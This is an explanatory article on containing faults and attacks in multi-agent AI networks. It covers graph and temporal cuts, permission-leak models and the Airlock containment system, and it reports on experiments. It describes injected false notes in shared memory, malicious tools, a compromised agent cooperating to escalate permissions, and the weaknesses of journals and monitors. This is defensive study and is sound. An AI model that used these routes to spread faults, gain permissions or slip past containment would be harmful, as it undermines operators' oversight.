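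The damage depended heavily on which model the agents used. Without a defence, malicious tools affected far more GPT-4o-mini agents than Qwen3-235B agents, while misleading claims affected more Qwen3-235B agents. Huang and colleagues proposed a defence in which a separate agent reviews and corrects messages, and its effect also depended on the model. Against misleading quiz claims, it reduced the share of agents affected from 59.3% to 26.9% with GPT-4o-mini, but only from 79.3% to 76.3% with Qwen3-235B.

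INFA-GUARD needs at least one round of messages before it can identify anyone, and A could already have emailed customers by then. It also learns from artificial attacks with known culprits, so its results may not carry over to attacks that look different. (A later section covers a test of G-Safeguard against other ways of containing a fault.)

### Which patterns hold up

Long chains do badly in several of these experiments. They had the largest loss of accuracy in Huang and colleagues' tests and the highest attack success in MESA's customer-service tests. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) instead measures how often agents carry out harmful tasks. In OS-Harm, a set of tests for agents that operate a computer, the rate was 4.5% for a single agent, 9.1% for a star, 13.6% for a mesh and 15.9% for a chain.

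The evidence on dense networks is mixed. The mesh was the safest network in MESA's customer-service tests, but errors quickly took over the meshes in *From Spark to Fire*. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, a mesh did worse than a single agent on OS-Harm but better than a single agent on BrowserART, a similar set of tests for agents that use a web browser. The researchers wrote in an accompanying post that they had expected the effects to at least be in the same direction and still can't fully explain why they weren't. They recommend testing each system as a whole.

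Some of the disagreement probably comes from whether extra connections give an agent independent information, which helps, or repeat the same false claim, which hurts. The number of messages matters too, since in Niu and colleagues' model extra links increase contagion only if agents then send more messages in total.

The company could still use a ranking to decide where to put its next detector, preferably after probing its own network. But a ranking scores each channel separately, so the highest-scoring ones may all lie on the same path. In the company's message-only network, C→V and V→D rank highest on the graph features. Blocking both would protect production, but W could still reach customers through P→A and A→Y. Blocking W→P, which ranks third, would cut W off from both production and customers.

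## Graphs that change while the agents work

Reachable sets and cuts are computed from a single fixed graph of the network, but agents use their channels at different times. If the coder C reads the shared memory M at nine o'clock and the web reader W writes to it at ten, W's notes can't affect what C read at nine, even though the graph contains the path W→M→C. A network can also gain edges during a run when agents start other agents, pass on permissions or install tools.

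### Paths that respect time

A *temporal graph* lists the times at which each edge is available. Michail (2015), in *An Introduction to Temporal Graphs*, defines a *time-respecting path* as a path whose edges come at strictly increasing times. Suppose each edge in the company's network carries something once a day, in this order:

| Step | Edges in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | P→A, P→C |
| 2 | M→C |
| 3 | W→M |
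| 4 | M→A |
| 5 | A→Y, C→V |
| 6 | V→D, A→M |
| 7 | D→X |
| 8 | W→P |

To find what W can affect, the company goes through the timetable in order and keeps a list of affected nodes, starting with W. Whenever an edge leaves a node added at an earlier step, the company adds the node at the other end. It adds M at step 3, A at step 4, outbound mail Y at step 5 and P at step 8. It never adds C, V, D or production X, because C read M before W wrote to M, and P handed out the day's work before W reported. On this timetable, W can mislead customers that day but can't affect production.

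If a log records only the minute, W→M and M→C may carry the same time, which hides their order. Zschoche, Fluschnik and colleagues (2017), in *The Complexity of Finding Small Separators in Temporal Graphs*, distinguish *strict* paths, which cross at most one edge per time step, from *non-strict* paths, which may cross several. They suggest that the non-strict version may be safer when nobody knows how fast something spreads. For the company, this means assuming that W wrote first whenever the log doesn't show the order.

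The protection for X also lasts only a day. The next morning, P hands out work based on W's report, C reads W's note at step 2, and the fault can reach X at step 7. In a network that runs for months, timing mostly delays a fault. If every edge is used repeatedly and every node keeps what it has received, the fault stays at each node until the next edge is used, so any path in the ordinary graph eventually becomes time-respecting.

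### Snapshots and what stores keep

The *underlying graph* contains every edge that exists at any time, including edges that will appear later. If it has no path from one agent to another, the first cannot influence the second under any timetable. However, it can also contain paths along which influence cannot travel, such as the path from W to X on the first day.

A *snapshot* contains only the edges available at one moment, so it can miss real influence. The snapshot at step 5 contains A→Y and C→V. It has no path from W to Y, but the email A sends at that step may repeat W's false note. No snapshot from this timetable contains a path from W to Y, because the three edges on that path are available at different steps (3, 4 and 5).

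Deleting W makes this worse. Suppose an operator notices the fault just after step 3, shuts W down and redraws the graph. W and its edges are gone, so the new graph shows no compromised agent and no path to a sink. But M still holds the note and can pass it on. The search therefore has to start from W and everything it could have affected before the shutdown.

Michail describes the *static expansion*, which turns a temporal graph into an ordinary one without losing the order of events. It contains a copy of every node for every moment. An edge from W to M at step 3 becomes an edge from W's copy at step 2 to M's copy at step 3. A waiting edge also connects each copy to the same node's next copy, and represents the node keeping what it has. For the company's day, this gives 9 × 9 = 81 copies, 72 waiting edges and 11 edges for the channels. An ordinary search of this graph finds exactly what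 W can affect through time-respecting paths.

A fault can persist from one step to the next along a waiting edge. W's note gets from step 3 to step 4 along M's waiting edge, even if W no longer exists by then. Wiping a store removes a waiting edge, and so does starting an agent on each task with an empty text window, provided that no file restores the agent's old notes.

Wiping M every night wouldn't be enough to protect X, because P still has W's report in memory and can pass the fault to C the next morning.

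### Cuts on a timetable

Timing can lower the cost of a cut. In the underlying graph, the lowest-cost way to protect both sinks was to stop A and D, at a cost of 4. On the one-day timetable, stopping A alone is enough and costs 3. This works only if software enforces the timetable. If C decides for itself when to consult M, it might do so again at step 4, so the company would need a gate that closes M to C after step 2.

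The static expansion also helps to find timed cuts. Blocking one use of a channel removes one edge from the expansion, so the ordinary max-flow method still works if the waiting edges have capacities too large to cut. Berman (1996), in *Vulnerability of scheduled networks and a generalization of Menger's theorem*, proved that if each edge represents one scheduled use of a channel, the smallest number of edges that must fail to stop all timed paths equals the largest number of timed paths that share no edge.

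Berman also showed that the result fails if the company removes whole nodes, or whole channels that the company uses more than once. The company's network is too simple to show the failure for nodes, but a network with three relays can show it. Suppose W can influence the payment tool Z only through the relays R₁, R₂ and R₃.

| Time | Edges in use |
|---|---|
| 1 | W→R₁ |
| 2 | R₁→R₂, R₁→R₃ |
| 3 | R₂→Z |
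| 4 | W→R₂ |
| 5 | R₂→R₃ |
| 6 | R₃→Z |

The company has to stop two relays to block every time-respecting path from W to Z. Stopping only R₁ leaves W→R₂→R₃→Z, stopping only R₂ leaves W→R₁→R₃→Z, and stopping only R₃ leaves W→R₁→R₂→Z. Yet every time-respecting path uses at least two of the three relays, so any two paths share a relay. In a static graph where any two paths share a relay, Menger's theorem guarantees that stopping one relay is enough.

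If we ignore the contact times, W→R₂→Z and W→R₁→R₃→Z are separate paths, and the theorem correctly requires two stops. But nothing can pass from W to Z through R₂ alone, because R₂ contacts Z before it hears from W. The timing therefore reduces the number of separate paths without reducing the number of stops needed to cut the network.

The edge version still holds here. W→R₁→R₂→Z and W→R₂→R₃→Z share no edge, and blocking the two edges out of W stops everything.

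For nodes, the gap between the number of separate paths and the size of the smallest cut can be arbitrarily large. According to Michail, the construction extends to 2k − 1 relays, where every timed path uses at least k relays and any k relays have some timed path running through them. With 99 relays, no two paths would be separate, but the company would have to stop 50 relays to cut every path. The number of separate paths is therefore no longer a reliable guide to how large a cut must be.

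Kempe, Kleinberg and Kumar's *Connectivity and Inference Problems for Temporal Networks* (2002; conference version 2000) characterises the graphs on which the node version holds and gives a fast algorithm for finding separate paths on them. On general graphs the problem is NP-complete, and Berman showed that even deciding whether there are two timed paths with no shared node is NP-complete.

The expansion shows that the problem is hard because stopping R₂ removes all of its copies at once, much as switching off a message service removes many channels at once. Spirakis, Mertzios and colleagues (2013), in *Temporal Network Optimization Subject to Connectivity Constraints*, restored a version of Menger's theorem by having the defender block everything a node sends at one particular time, rather than stop the node for good. The smallest number of these pauses that separates two nodes equals the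 largest number of timed paths between them, no two of which leave the same node at the same time. An ordinary flow calculation finds this number. A company that can pause agents briefly therefore has an easier problem than one that can only shut them down.

Finding the fewest agents to shut down is hard even with very few time steps. Zschoche and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for non-strict paths with two or more steps. For strict paths, they found a fast algorithm for up to four steps and proved NP-completeness for five or more. Kempe and colleagues had earlier shown hardness only for twelve or more. These results concern two-way links, but they carry over to influence graphs because two directed edges with the same times can represent each link.

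The problem is easier for non-strict paths if only a few agents have connections that change. Zschoche and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose exponential part depends only on the number of those agents. For strict paths, the problem stays NP-complete even if no connection ever changes. The number of steps then limits path length, and finding the fewest agents whose removal leaves no short path is hard, although finding the fewest whose removal leaves no path at all is easy.

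Checking a proposed cut takes one pass through the timetable. The company has six agents and stores that it might stop, so it could test all 2⁶ = 64 combinations. In a large network, it can compute an ordinary minimum cut of the underlying graph, which protects the sinks on every timetable but may stop more agents than necessary.

### When agents change the permissions

A timetable describes changes known in advance, but agents that create other agents or pass on permissions can add edges that nobody has listed. The company then needs to know which permissions could ever exist under its rules.

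Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question for programs and files. Their model uses an *access matrix*, with a row for each active *subject*, such as a program or an agent, and a column for each *object*. Every subject is also an object, so the full matrix for the company has six rows and nine columns. Part of it might look like this:

| | M | X | Y |
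|---|---|---|---|
| W | write | | |
| A | read, write | | use |
| C | read | | |
| D | | use | |

A fixed list of *commands* changes the matrix. Each command tests whether certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a sequence of simple operations, each of which adds or deletes a right or creates or destroys a subject or an object. One command might be "if P owns agent N and P may read M, give N the right to read M". The commands can run in any order, which suits agents that choose their own next steps.

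A right *leaks* if some sequence of commands puts it into a cell that didn't contain it. Some leaks are intentional, since an administrator must be able to grant permissions. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted subjects from the matrix before asking whether a right can leak to anyone else.

They proved that the question is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every set of commands and every starting matrix. The proof builds a matrix that imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape:

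1. Each tape cell becomes a subject that owns the subject for the next cell, which keeps the cells in order.
2. A subject's rights over itself record the symbol in its cell. The subject for the cell that the machine is reading also has a right that records the machine's current state.
3. Each command performs one move of the machine by replacing these rights, and creates a new subject when the machine needs more tape.
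4. The right that represents the machine's final state leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state.

No algorithm can predict for every Turing machine whether it will reach its final state, so none can predict every leak. There is even a fixed set of commands for which no algorithm can predict leaks from every starting matrix.

*The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, corrects two errors in the original paper, but the main result stands. It also proves that it is undecidable whether a particular subject can gain a particular right over a particular object. The company would face this question if it wanted to know whether W could ever gain permission to use X.

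Despite this result, it may still be possible to prove that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the safety problem to ambiguity in programming languages. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but language designers use restricted grammars that they can prove unambiguous. The hard part is finding restrictions that make permissions predictable and still leave the system useful.

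| Restriction on the rules | Can an algorithm always predict leaks? |
|---|---|
| None | no |
| Commands never delete or destroy anything | no |
| Commands never create anything | yes, but it may take impractically long |
| Each command performs a single operation | yes, and quickly for any fixed set of commands |

The second row comes from Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, a lecture on this work. If nothing can be created, the number of possible matrices is finite but can be enormous. Six agents, nine nodes and three kinds of right give 162 possible entries, and so 2¹⁶² (about 6 × 10⁴⁸) matrices. Harrison and colleagues proved that the problem is then *PSPACE-complete*, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast general method exists. Limiting each command to one operation is too restrictive for most purposes, because a command couldn't both create a file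 and make the creator its owner.

### The take-grant model

The *take-grant model* allows unlimited creation but fixes the rules for passing rights on. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a fast algorithm for it. Bishop (1988), in *The Sharing of Rights and Information in a Capability-Based Protection System*, sets out the rules on a graph whose edges carry rights:

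- *Take*: if x has the take right over y, x can copy any right that y holds.
- *Grant*: if x has the grant right over y, x can give y any right that x holds.
- *Create*: x can create a new node and have any rights over it.
- *Remove*: x can give up any of its rights.

Only subjects can apply the rules. Objects such as files are passive but can hold rights, as when a file contains an access token.

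Suppose the planner P has the grant right over A and C so that it can delegate work, and nobody else has a take or grant right. It might seem that permissions can move only downwards from P. But A's permission to send email can also move up to P:

1. P creates a file F and has take and grant rights over it.
2. P gives A the grant right over F.
3. A puts its email permission into F.
4. P takes the permission from F.

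P can then grant the permission to C. This requires A to cooperate, which it might do if compromised. Bishop shows that what two subjects can share doesn't depend on the direction of the take or grant edge between them or on which of the two rights it carries. Subjects connected by these edges, such as P, A and C here, form an *island*, and any right that one of them has is available to all the others.

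Rights can also pass between islands through an object, but one subject must be able to grant rights to the object and the other must be able to take them from it. If both can only take from it, neither can put rights there for the other to take.

A subject can gain a right exactly when some node already holds it and a suitable chain of islands and objects connects the two. No such chain connects D to anyone, so D's permission to use X stays with D, however many agents P creates. New nodes such as F can't connect islands that weren't already connected, so the algorithm needs only the starting graph and runs in time proportional to that graph's size.

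These rules cover only rights, so Bishop adds separate ones for information, including a *post* rule that covers paths through a store, such as W→M→C. The company has to find out which rights could spread, and then what influence those rights would allow.

### Analysing every graph the rules allow

The company can do this by drawing every edge that could ever exist under its rules, then searching and cutting that graph as before. Under the take-grant rules, P and C could both gain A's permission to send email, so the graph needs the edges P→Y and C→Y. C's permission to send repairs to V could also spread, which adds P→V and A→V. P could gain access to M, and C could gain permission to write to M.

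Of the four smallest node cuts found earlier, only {P, M} still protects both sinks from W. The other three, {A, C}, {A, V} and {A, D}, leave the path W→P→Y open. The cut {P, M} still works because W can't gain any rights, and any agent that W creates can reach only what W could already reach.

A gate on A→Y also stops being enough, because C might send the email instead. The company should put the gate at the mail service and check every message, no matter which agent sends it. That gate will also cover agents created later.

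These added edges may overstate the risk. The take-grant model lets P pass on anything it holds, whereas the company's software might let P delegate only a few listed permissions, or might narrow permissions at each delegation. The graph is still a safe over-approximation if the take-grant rules can reproduce every change that the company's rules allow.

For more specific rules, the company can calculate its own outer limit. It assumes that nobody ever loses a right and draws one node for each kind of agent instead of one for each agent. It then applies the rules until no new right appears. The process must end because the numbers of nodes and rights are fixed.

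The result includes every right that could arise in practice. Harrison and colleagues' commands test only whether rights are present, so keeping extra rights can't stop a command from running. Merging agents of the same kind can't either, because the merged node has all their rights. But some real rules test whether a right or a past action is *absent*, such as a rule that lets an agent send email only if it hasn't read a confidential file. The calculation must treat these tests as always passed.

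For example, suppose P can start any number of helpers that read web pages, write to M and report back to P. A single node N with the edges P→N, N→P and N→M represents all of them. Stopping P and M protects the sinks from every helper, however many P starts.

Merging can create false alarms. If P starts one helper for each of two rival customers, merging the helpers into a single node will make the customers' data appear to mix. The company can avoid this by treating the two helpers as different kinds of agent, provided that software keeps their permissions separate.

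The company also needs a rule for new tools. If C can install any tool it finds, the company can't list the sinks or assign harm weights to them. If C is limited to an approved list, the company adds every tool on the list to the graph as though C had already installed it.

When staff want to change the rules, they can repeat the analysis before the change takes effect. Harrison and colleagues thought that, at a minimum, people should be able to tell whether giving away a right could let it spread to someone unauthorised. Suppose an engineer proposes giving P the take right over D so that P can finish a deployment when D is busy. D would join the island of P, A and C, and all three could gain permission to install software on X without V's review. In the take-grant model, the test takes one quick search of the graph, so software could run it before approving each new permission.

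## Containing a fault in a running system

A cut around the web reader W fully protects the rest of the network only if the company installs it before the fault leaves W. Suppose W saves a false note in the shared memory M at 14:00, and an alert identifies the note at 14:05. Shutting W down does not undo the note's effect on agents that have already read it. It may not even end W's own work, because a task's queued jobs, scheduled jobs and delegated credentials can remain after its process ends, as *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out. The company could stop every agent instead, but it would lose work unrelated to the note.

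Airlock, the system that Zhan and colleagues built, works out which tasks the fault has reached and blocks their routes to *protected* sinks, while everything else keeps running. Protected sinks are those where the operator has decided that no bad output may arrive.

### Tracing what the fault has reached

Airlock relies on the control program on each host, through which agents send all their data and actions. The program also starts tasks, and as in *Bounded Agents*, a new task receives no permission that its parent task lacks. These parent–child links form a *delegation tree*. Each task has a time limit and a quota, and the control program can pause it or revoke its permissions. But the tree doesn't show who has influenced whom. For example, the planner P may have started a coding task that is now acting on W's note.

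The control programs therefore also keep journals of what each task reads, sends and does. A central controller joins the journals into a *provenance graph*, whose nodes are individual tasks and document versions, so one agent can have both a tainted task and a healthy one.

Let X₀ be the set of origins that the alert names. A node v is tainted if it belongs to X₀, or if it used the output of a tainted node u after u became tainted:

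t_taint(u) ≤ t_use(u→v)

This applies the idea of a time-respecting path to recorded events instead of a timetable. In the example, the journals might show the following, where A₁ is a task of the analyst A, C₁ and C₂ are tasks of the coder C, and V₁ is a task of the reviewer V.

| Time | Event | Status at 14:05 |
|---|---|---|
| 13:58 | A₁ reads M and starts writing to customers | healthy |
| 14:00 | W saves the false note in M | origin |
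| 14:01 | C₁ reads the note and starts a repair | tainted |
| 14:02 | C₂ starts a repair for another library without reading the note | healthy |
| 14:03 | V₁ receives C₁'s repair | tainted |

The trace finds only C₁ and V₁ tainted. A response based on the company's graph would also stop A₁ and C₂, because W can reach all eight other nodes in that graph. If C handled both repairs in one continuing conversation, C₂ would also be tainted, because Airlock treats earlier turns of a conversation as input to later ones.

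Airlock's default response, *full quarantine*, follows directly from the trace. The controller pauses every tainted task, revokes its permission to act on the outside world, and holds every tainted document and pending action.

### Choosing what to block

Quarantine can stop more than necessary. A tainted assistant might still answer most questions correctly, and the operator may care only that it doesn't control any equipment. For such cases, Airlock has a second response, the *optimized cut*.

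The controller makes its cuts in a graph of live work, which contains running tasks, unread messages, pending actions and the next steps that each task's permissions allow. It can't cut the provenance graph, because nobody can block a message that has already arrived. Leaving out finished work keeps the live graph small. Over 40 simulated workflows, the provenance graph grew from 310 to 8,164 nodes, while the live graph shrank from 371 to 311.

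Each switch has a cost, made up of a base of 0.01 and an estimate of the healthy work that the switch would interrupt. Interrupting tainted work adds nothing. The controller looks for the cheapest set of switches that separates the tainted tasks from the protected sinks, but it counts a switch as blocking an edge only if the command will arrive in time:

t_now + β + L < d(e)

Here d(e) is the earliest time the fault could cross edge e, L is the time allowed for a command to take effect at the relevant host (0.4 seconds by default), and β is the time allowed for planning (0.05 seconds by default).

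Suppose V₁ is about to approve C₁'s repair. Pausing V₁ has a penalty of only 0.01, because its work is already tainted. Revoking the deployer D's right to install software has a penalty of 0.51, because D has one healthy task under way and the formula adds 0.5 for each healthy task that a revocation restricts. But V₁'s approval could reach D in 0.3 seconds, before a pause would be certain to take effect. The installation is at least two seconds away, so only the revocation is certain to take effect in time. The deadline therefore moves the cut towards production and increases its penalty.

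One switch can remove many edges, so this is a form of the minimum label cut problem, which is NP-hard in general. Airlock usually avoids the difficulty because the switches on a single task are nested. Pausing a task stops everything it sends, blocking its outside actions stops part of that, and revoking one permission stops some of those actions.

Suppose a tainted A task can email customers through Y and save findings in M, and both routes lead to a protected sink. The controller assigns a penalty of 3 to pausing the task, 1 to revoking its email permission, and 1.5 to holding its findings. It can model these choices as pipes whose capacities equal the penalties. All flow out of A passes through the pipe for pausing the task, then splits between the email pipe towards Y and the findings pipe towards M. Cutting a pipe represents taking that action. The minimum cut removes the email and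 findings pipes, for a total of 2.5 rather than 3, so A keeps running but can't send email or save its findings.

Zhan and colleagues prove that a single max-flow calculation can find the set of switches with the lowest total weight that contains a fault. The proof requires that each switch act at one node, and that any two switches at the same node either remove entirely different edges or be nested, with one removing every edge the other removes. The flow network can't represent partial overlap, such as when one switch stops emails and findings and another stops findings and web requests.

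Shared credentials also break the condition. If A and D use the service account K, revoking K removes edges at two nodes. When there are 12 or fewer such exceptional switches, the controller runs one max-flow calculation for each on-or-off combination, at most 4,096 in total. When there are more than 12, it uses an integer-programming solver. Unequal command delays can also break the nesting, so the controller checks each live graph before relying on the fast method.

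### Blocking first and releasing after confirmation

The agents keep working while the controller calculates. A command may arrive late, or a journal entry may show that a message got out just before the block. The 0.4-second allowance is only an estimate, and at the busiest site 1% of commands took about 2.3 seconds or longer. Airlock therefore releases nothing until it has confirmed that the block works, a procedure that Zhan and colleagues call *fence-then-prune*:

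1. The controller sends out an initial cut and labels everything that the fault can still reach behind it. Each host then holds anything new that a labelled task tries to send. If the cut might not act in time, the controller also holds everything leaving the tainted tasks.
2. Each host applies its commands and replies with its current position in the journal. The controller reads the journal up to that position, which shows it everything that escaped before the block took effect.
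3. The controller updates the taint and checks whether the confirmed blocks still separate it from the protected sinks. If so, containment has *converged*, at a time written τ₁.
4. The controller calculates the cheapest cut on the updated graph, waits for the hosts to confirm any new blocks, and only then lifts the temporary holds it no longer needs. Revoked permissions stay revoked.

Suppose V₁'s approval reached D just before the hold on V₁ took effect. Without step 2, the controller might release D once the hold on V₁ was confirmed, and D would install the bad repair. With step 2, the controller finds the approval in the journal, marks D's task as tainted and keeps production X blocked.

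The safety theorem says that from τ₁ onwards, no tainted action takes effect at any protected sink that the check covered. This includes the period in which the controller refines the cut and lifts holds. The theorem assumes that:

- every message and outside action passes through software that enforces the blocks
- the alert's list of origins contains every true source of the fault
- once a host has confirmed a block, nothing in that block's scope gets through, and the host checks each outside action again at the moment of carrying it out
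- the labels cover everything the fault can still reach, and hosts hold new output from labelled tasks before it can take effect
- the controller combines all relevant journals up to a common point in time, or treats doubtful cases as tainted
- the controller lifts a hold only if the remaining blocks still form a cut
- the hosts, journals, gateway and controller may crash or lose contact but otherwise work correctly, and the agents don't attack them

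The proof uses the set S of everything the fault can reach through unblocked edges. At τ₁, S contains no protected sink. A message that crosses an edge from S arrives somewhere already in S, so S doesn't grow. A new edge from S begins on hold because of the labels. Additional blocks can only shrink S, and the release rule forbids any release that would add a protected sink to it. Therefore, no later event can open a path from the fault to a protected sink.

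Each condition matters. In a simplified simulation of the protocol, there were no leaks after convergence when all the conditions held, but labelling too little of what the fault could reach led to leaks in 31 of 400 runs. The theorem doesn't guarantee that τ₁ will ever come, since a host that loses contact can delay it indefinitely, and it doesn't cover actions that take effect between the alert and τ₁.

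### What selective containment saves

Zhan and colleagues compared Airlock with simpler responses in 54 runs of seven workflows. Each workflow had seven agents spread over three sites. Scripted workers replaced language models so that every response faced the same plan and fault. Every alert correctly named the origin. A run was *clean* if no tainted action reached a protected sink after the alert.

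| Response to the alert | Clean runs out of 54 | Median share of healthy work kept |
|---|---|---|
| Block the faulty output only | 3 | 100% |
| Cut the flagged agent's future edges, as G-Safeguard does | 12 | 100% |
| Stop the flagged agent's whole team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop everything downstream in the static graph | 54 | 38% |
| Block every protected kind of action | 54 | 65% |
| Hold tainted documents and actions, without pausing tasks | 54 | 94% |
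| Full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Optimized cut | 54 | 100% |

Stopping everything that the fault could reach in the static graph (fourth row) was always clean, but it lost 62% of the healthy work at risk in the median run because the graph over-approximates the fault's spread. Quarantine, which used a record of what tasks had actually read, was also always clean and lost 17%. The first three responses kept nearly all the healthy work but usually failed, because agents that had already read the bad output went on to act on it.

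The table is stronger evidence for tracing than for optimization. The sixth response, which just holds whatever the trace marks, was clean in every run and kept more work than quarantine did. A greedy method for choosing switches matched the optimized cut, with 54 clean runs and a median of 100%. Across 48 matched runs, the optimized cut kept an average of 4.3 percentage points more work than quarantine, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −1.8 to 10.6. In one combination of workflow and alert time, it kept 30.9 points less. The optimized cut also needed about twice as many control messages as quarantine (a median of 26.5, against 12).

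Quarantine and the optimized cut differed most when tainted tasks kept taking undeclared actions and starting new tasks. In ten runs of one workflow with this behaviour at its maximum rate, both were always clean, but quarantine kept 54% of the healthy work and the optimized cut kept 100%. This large gain may be specific to that workflow. In 1,860 pairs of simulated runs with spreading faults, the optimized cut was clean 0.91 percentage points more often but kept 0.76 points less work.

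Taking deadlines into account made little difference at normal speeds. When the researchers delayed commands by four seconds, a cut that ignored deadlines leaked in one of 12 runs, while the deadline-aware cut never leaked. That fits the theory, but a single leak is weak evidence for how much deadline awareness helps.

Common agent software offers cruder controls. In A2A, Google's system for connecting agents, cancelling the faulty agent was clean in only 12 of 42 runs with false content. Cancelling everything was clean in all 42 runs but saved none of the work that was at risk.

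### Smart-home tests with language models

Zhan and colleagues also tested Airlock on a physical smart home, in 161 runs across six combinations of language models, including Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Opus 5.5. A group of agents read a shared calendar, set the lamps in three meeting rooms and posted announcements. A separate assistant answered six questions about the day's schedule, and a scripted agent ran the lobby lights without using the calendar. The researchers corrupted one booking, either where the main planner read it or where one room's agent did.

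The model that read the corrupted booking accepted it in every run with a fault. Without containment, the Qwen agents carried out 60 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert, and the other models carried out 75. With quarantine or the optimized cut, there were none. Median convergence time ranged from 0.16 to 0.55 seconds, depending on the model and where the fault started.

When the fault started at the planner, quarantine stopped the assistant completely, so it answered none of the six questions. The optimized cut blocked only protected actions, and the assistant answered five of the six correctly in each run, all except the one about the room with the corrupted booking.

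The researchers checked Airlock's journals against the home system's records. Each of the 1,870 lamp changes matched a command in the journals, and none of the 704 lamp commands that Airlock held had reached a lamp. This supports the assumption of complete mediation for these lamps, but the check covered only a small installation whose designers had routed every lamp command through the gateway.

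A longer-running smart-home service, again with scripted workers, shows why containment has to cover tasks that have not yet run. When the alert came late, a median of seven wrong lamp commands had already taken effect and 13 more were still to come. Across the service and the seven workflows, only one of 76 preventable actions was waiting in a queue when the alert fired. Emptying the queues would have stopped only that one, because the other 75 would come from tasks that had not yet run.

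When alerts came early in the same service, the simpler response of blocking the faulty schedule worked better, keeping all 45 of the assistant's answers correct. Quarantine and the optimized cut each averaged nine correct answers, because in four of five runs the assistant read the schedule before the hold took effect. In simulation, the optimized cut blocked the read in all 120 runs once the researchers stopped counting tainted answers as useful work. An operator who assigns the wrong weights to the switches can therefore keep the lamps safe while the assistant still gives wrong answers.

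### When tracing goes wrong

Airlock depends on identifying where the fault began. In the company's network, someone might notice only that C's repair is wrong. Tracing forward from C would find V and D, but it would miss an email that A wrote after reading the same false note.

Zhan and colleagues tested this problem by giving the controller a single symptom. In all 36 runs, it ranked the task showing the symptom as the most likely origin and the true origin second. Containment starting from the symptom was clean in 27 runs. It was not clean in any of the nine runs of the workflow where a faulty plan fed several branches, because the other branches also carried the fault. Starting from every plausible ancestor would be safer but would stop more healthy work.

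Airlock can raise some alerts itself. Its built-in detectors caught 35 of 36 faults in which a task exceeded its permissions or time limit. A false note breaks neither limit, so something else has to detect it.

The controller must also receive the journals quickly. With 63 agents spread over 16, 32 or 63 sites, the central record fell behind by tens of seconds. Only one of 22 runs was clean after the alert, and that was at 16 sites. The six runs at 63 sites had typical delays of 52 to 91 seconds. The controller correctly reported that it couldn't confirm containment and released nothing, but it couldn't stop actions that happened before the journal entries showing their causes reached it. The proposed fix is to divide the record-keeping among several machines. So far, the evidence of successful containment comes from about ten agents on three hosts.

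An attacker who could alter the journals would defeat the trace, and Airlock assumes that the journals are sound. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of systems that record what agents do, found that the published descriptions of these systems don't establish that their records would reveal tampering.

An accurate journal records what a task received, but not whether that input affected what the task did. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested this distinction in 400 scenarios, half of which involved real influence from an untrusted source on a sensitive action. FIDES, a system that treats a path from source to action as strong evidence of influence, raised 106 false alarms and missed 92 real cases. Forty of the misses came from four software frameworks in which FIDES raised no alarms, so some of the misses may be due to how it worked with those frameworks.

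The researchers' own system also compares the meaning of texts and asks a language model whether the action would have happened without the source. It raised 16 false alarms and missed 13 cases on the same benchmark, which the researchers built. It works after a run has finished and could help staff decide which tainted work to release. But because its verdict depends partly on a model's judgement, using it to clear tasks automatically would give up the guarantee of a fixed rule.

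Over-marking also hinders repairs. In a document-editing test of Airlock, three writes based on outdated text led the controller to mark 11 of 22 entries on a shared message board as tainted. When agents read the tainted text to correct it, the controller marked their corrections as tainted too, and it recalculated its response 23 times. Zhan and colleagues conclude that people need a way to declare repaired material clean.

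### Why stopping the spread does not repair memory

A cut changes where information can go next but doesn't change what agents and stores already hold. In the smart-home service, every late alert came after the assistant had stored the false schedule in its memory. The optimized cut stopped the wrong lamp commands, but the assistant gave no correct answers. Similarly, after blocking D, the company would still have a false note in M, a bad repair from C₁ and perhaps a summary that someone wrote from both.

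Deleting a note doesn't delete what agents derived from it. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems in which a stored item had to be deleted, corrected or replaced. Afterwards, agents could still access 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items, and more than nine in ten later actions used outdated information. None of the six systems was built to withdraw derived items.

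One method follows the provenance graph from the invalid item and withdraws everything derived from it before repairing anything. The method then rebuilds some of the withdrawn items from sources that are still valid. It returns an item to use only after that item and everything it depends on have passed validation.

Rebuilding takes work, so the method also has to select which items are worth rebuilding, which is another minimum cut problem. Suppose a customer summary is worth 5 more than the effort of rebuilding it, but it depends on a finding that is worth 2 less than the effort it needs. An unrelated repair plan is worth 1 less than its effort. The best choice is to rebuild the summary and the finding, for a net gain of 3, and leave out the plan. The method connects worthwhile items to the source with edges as large as their gains, and loss-making items to the sink with edges as large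 as their losses. An unbreakable edge from the summary to the finding ensures that the summary is never selected without the finding. The minimum cut is then 2, and the items on the source side are the ones to rebuild.

If the provenance graph is complete, the method by design leaves nothing invalid available, but much of what it withdraws never returns. After deletions, it restored 22.4% of the items it considered for repair in one benchmark and 5.1% in another. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%, because many items can't be rebuilt without the deleted source.

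Small gaps in the provenance record can leave many affected items undetected, because one missing edge can hide everything that agents later derived through it. When Zhao and colleagues removed 1% of the provenance edges, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did. A company whose journals are 99% complete could therefore still leave a sizeable part of the contamination in place.

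Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, tried to repair the failed task as well as the memory. Their method deletes the faulty memories, traces what depended on them, and reruns only the affected steps that lead to the final answer. It keeps an affected item if at least one unaffected source supports it. For instance, it would keep C₁'s choice of version if C₁ had also cited the library maintainer's website. The method doesn't check whether that source supports everything in the item, so some errors can remain.

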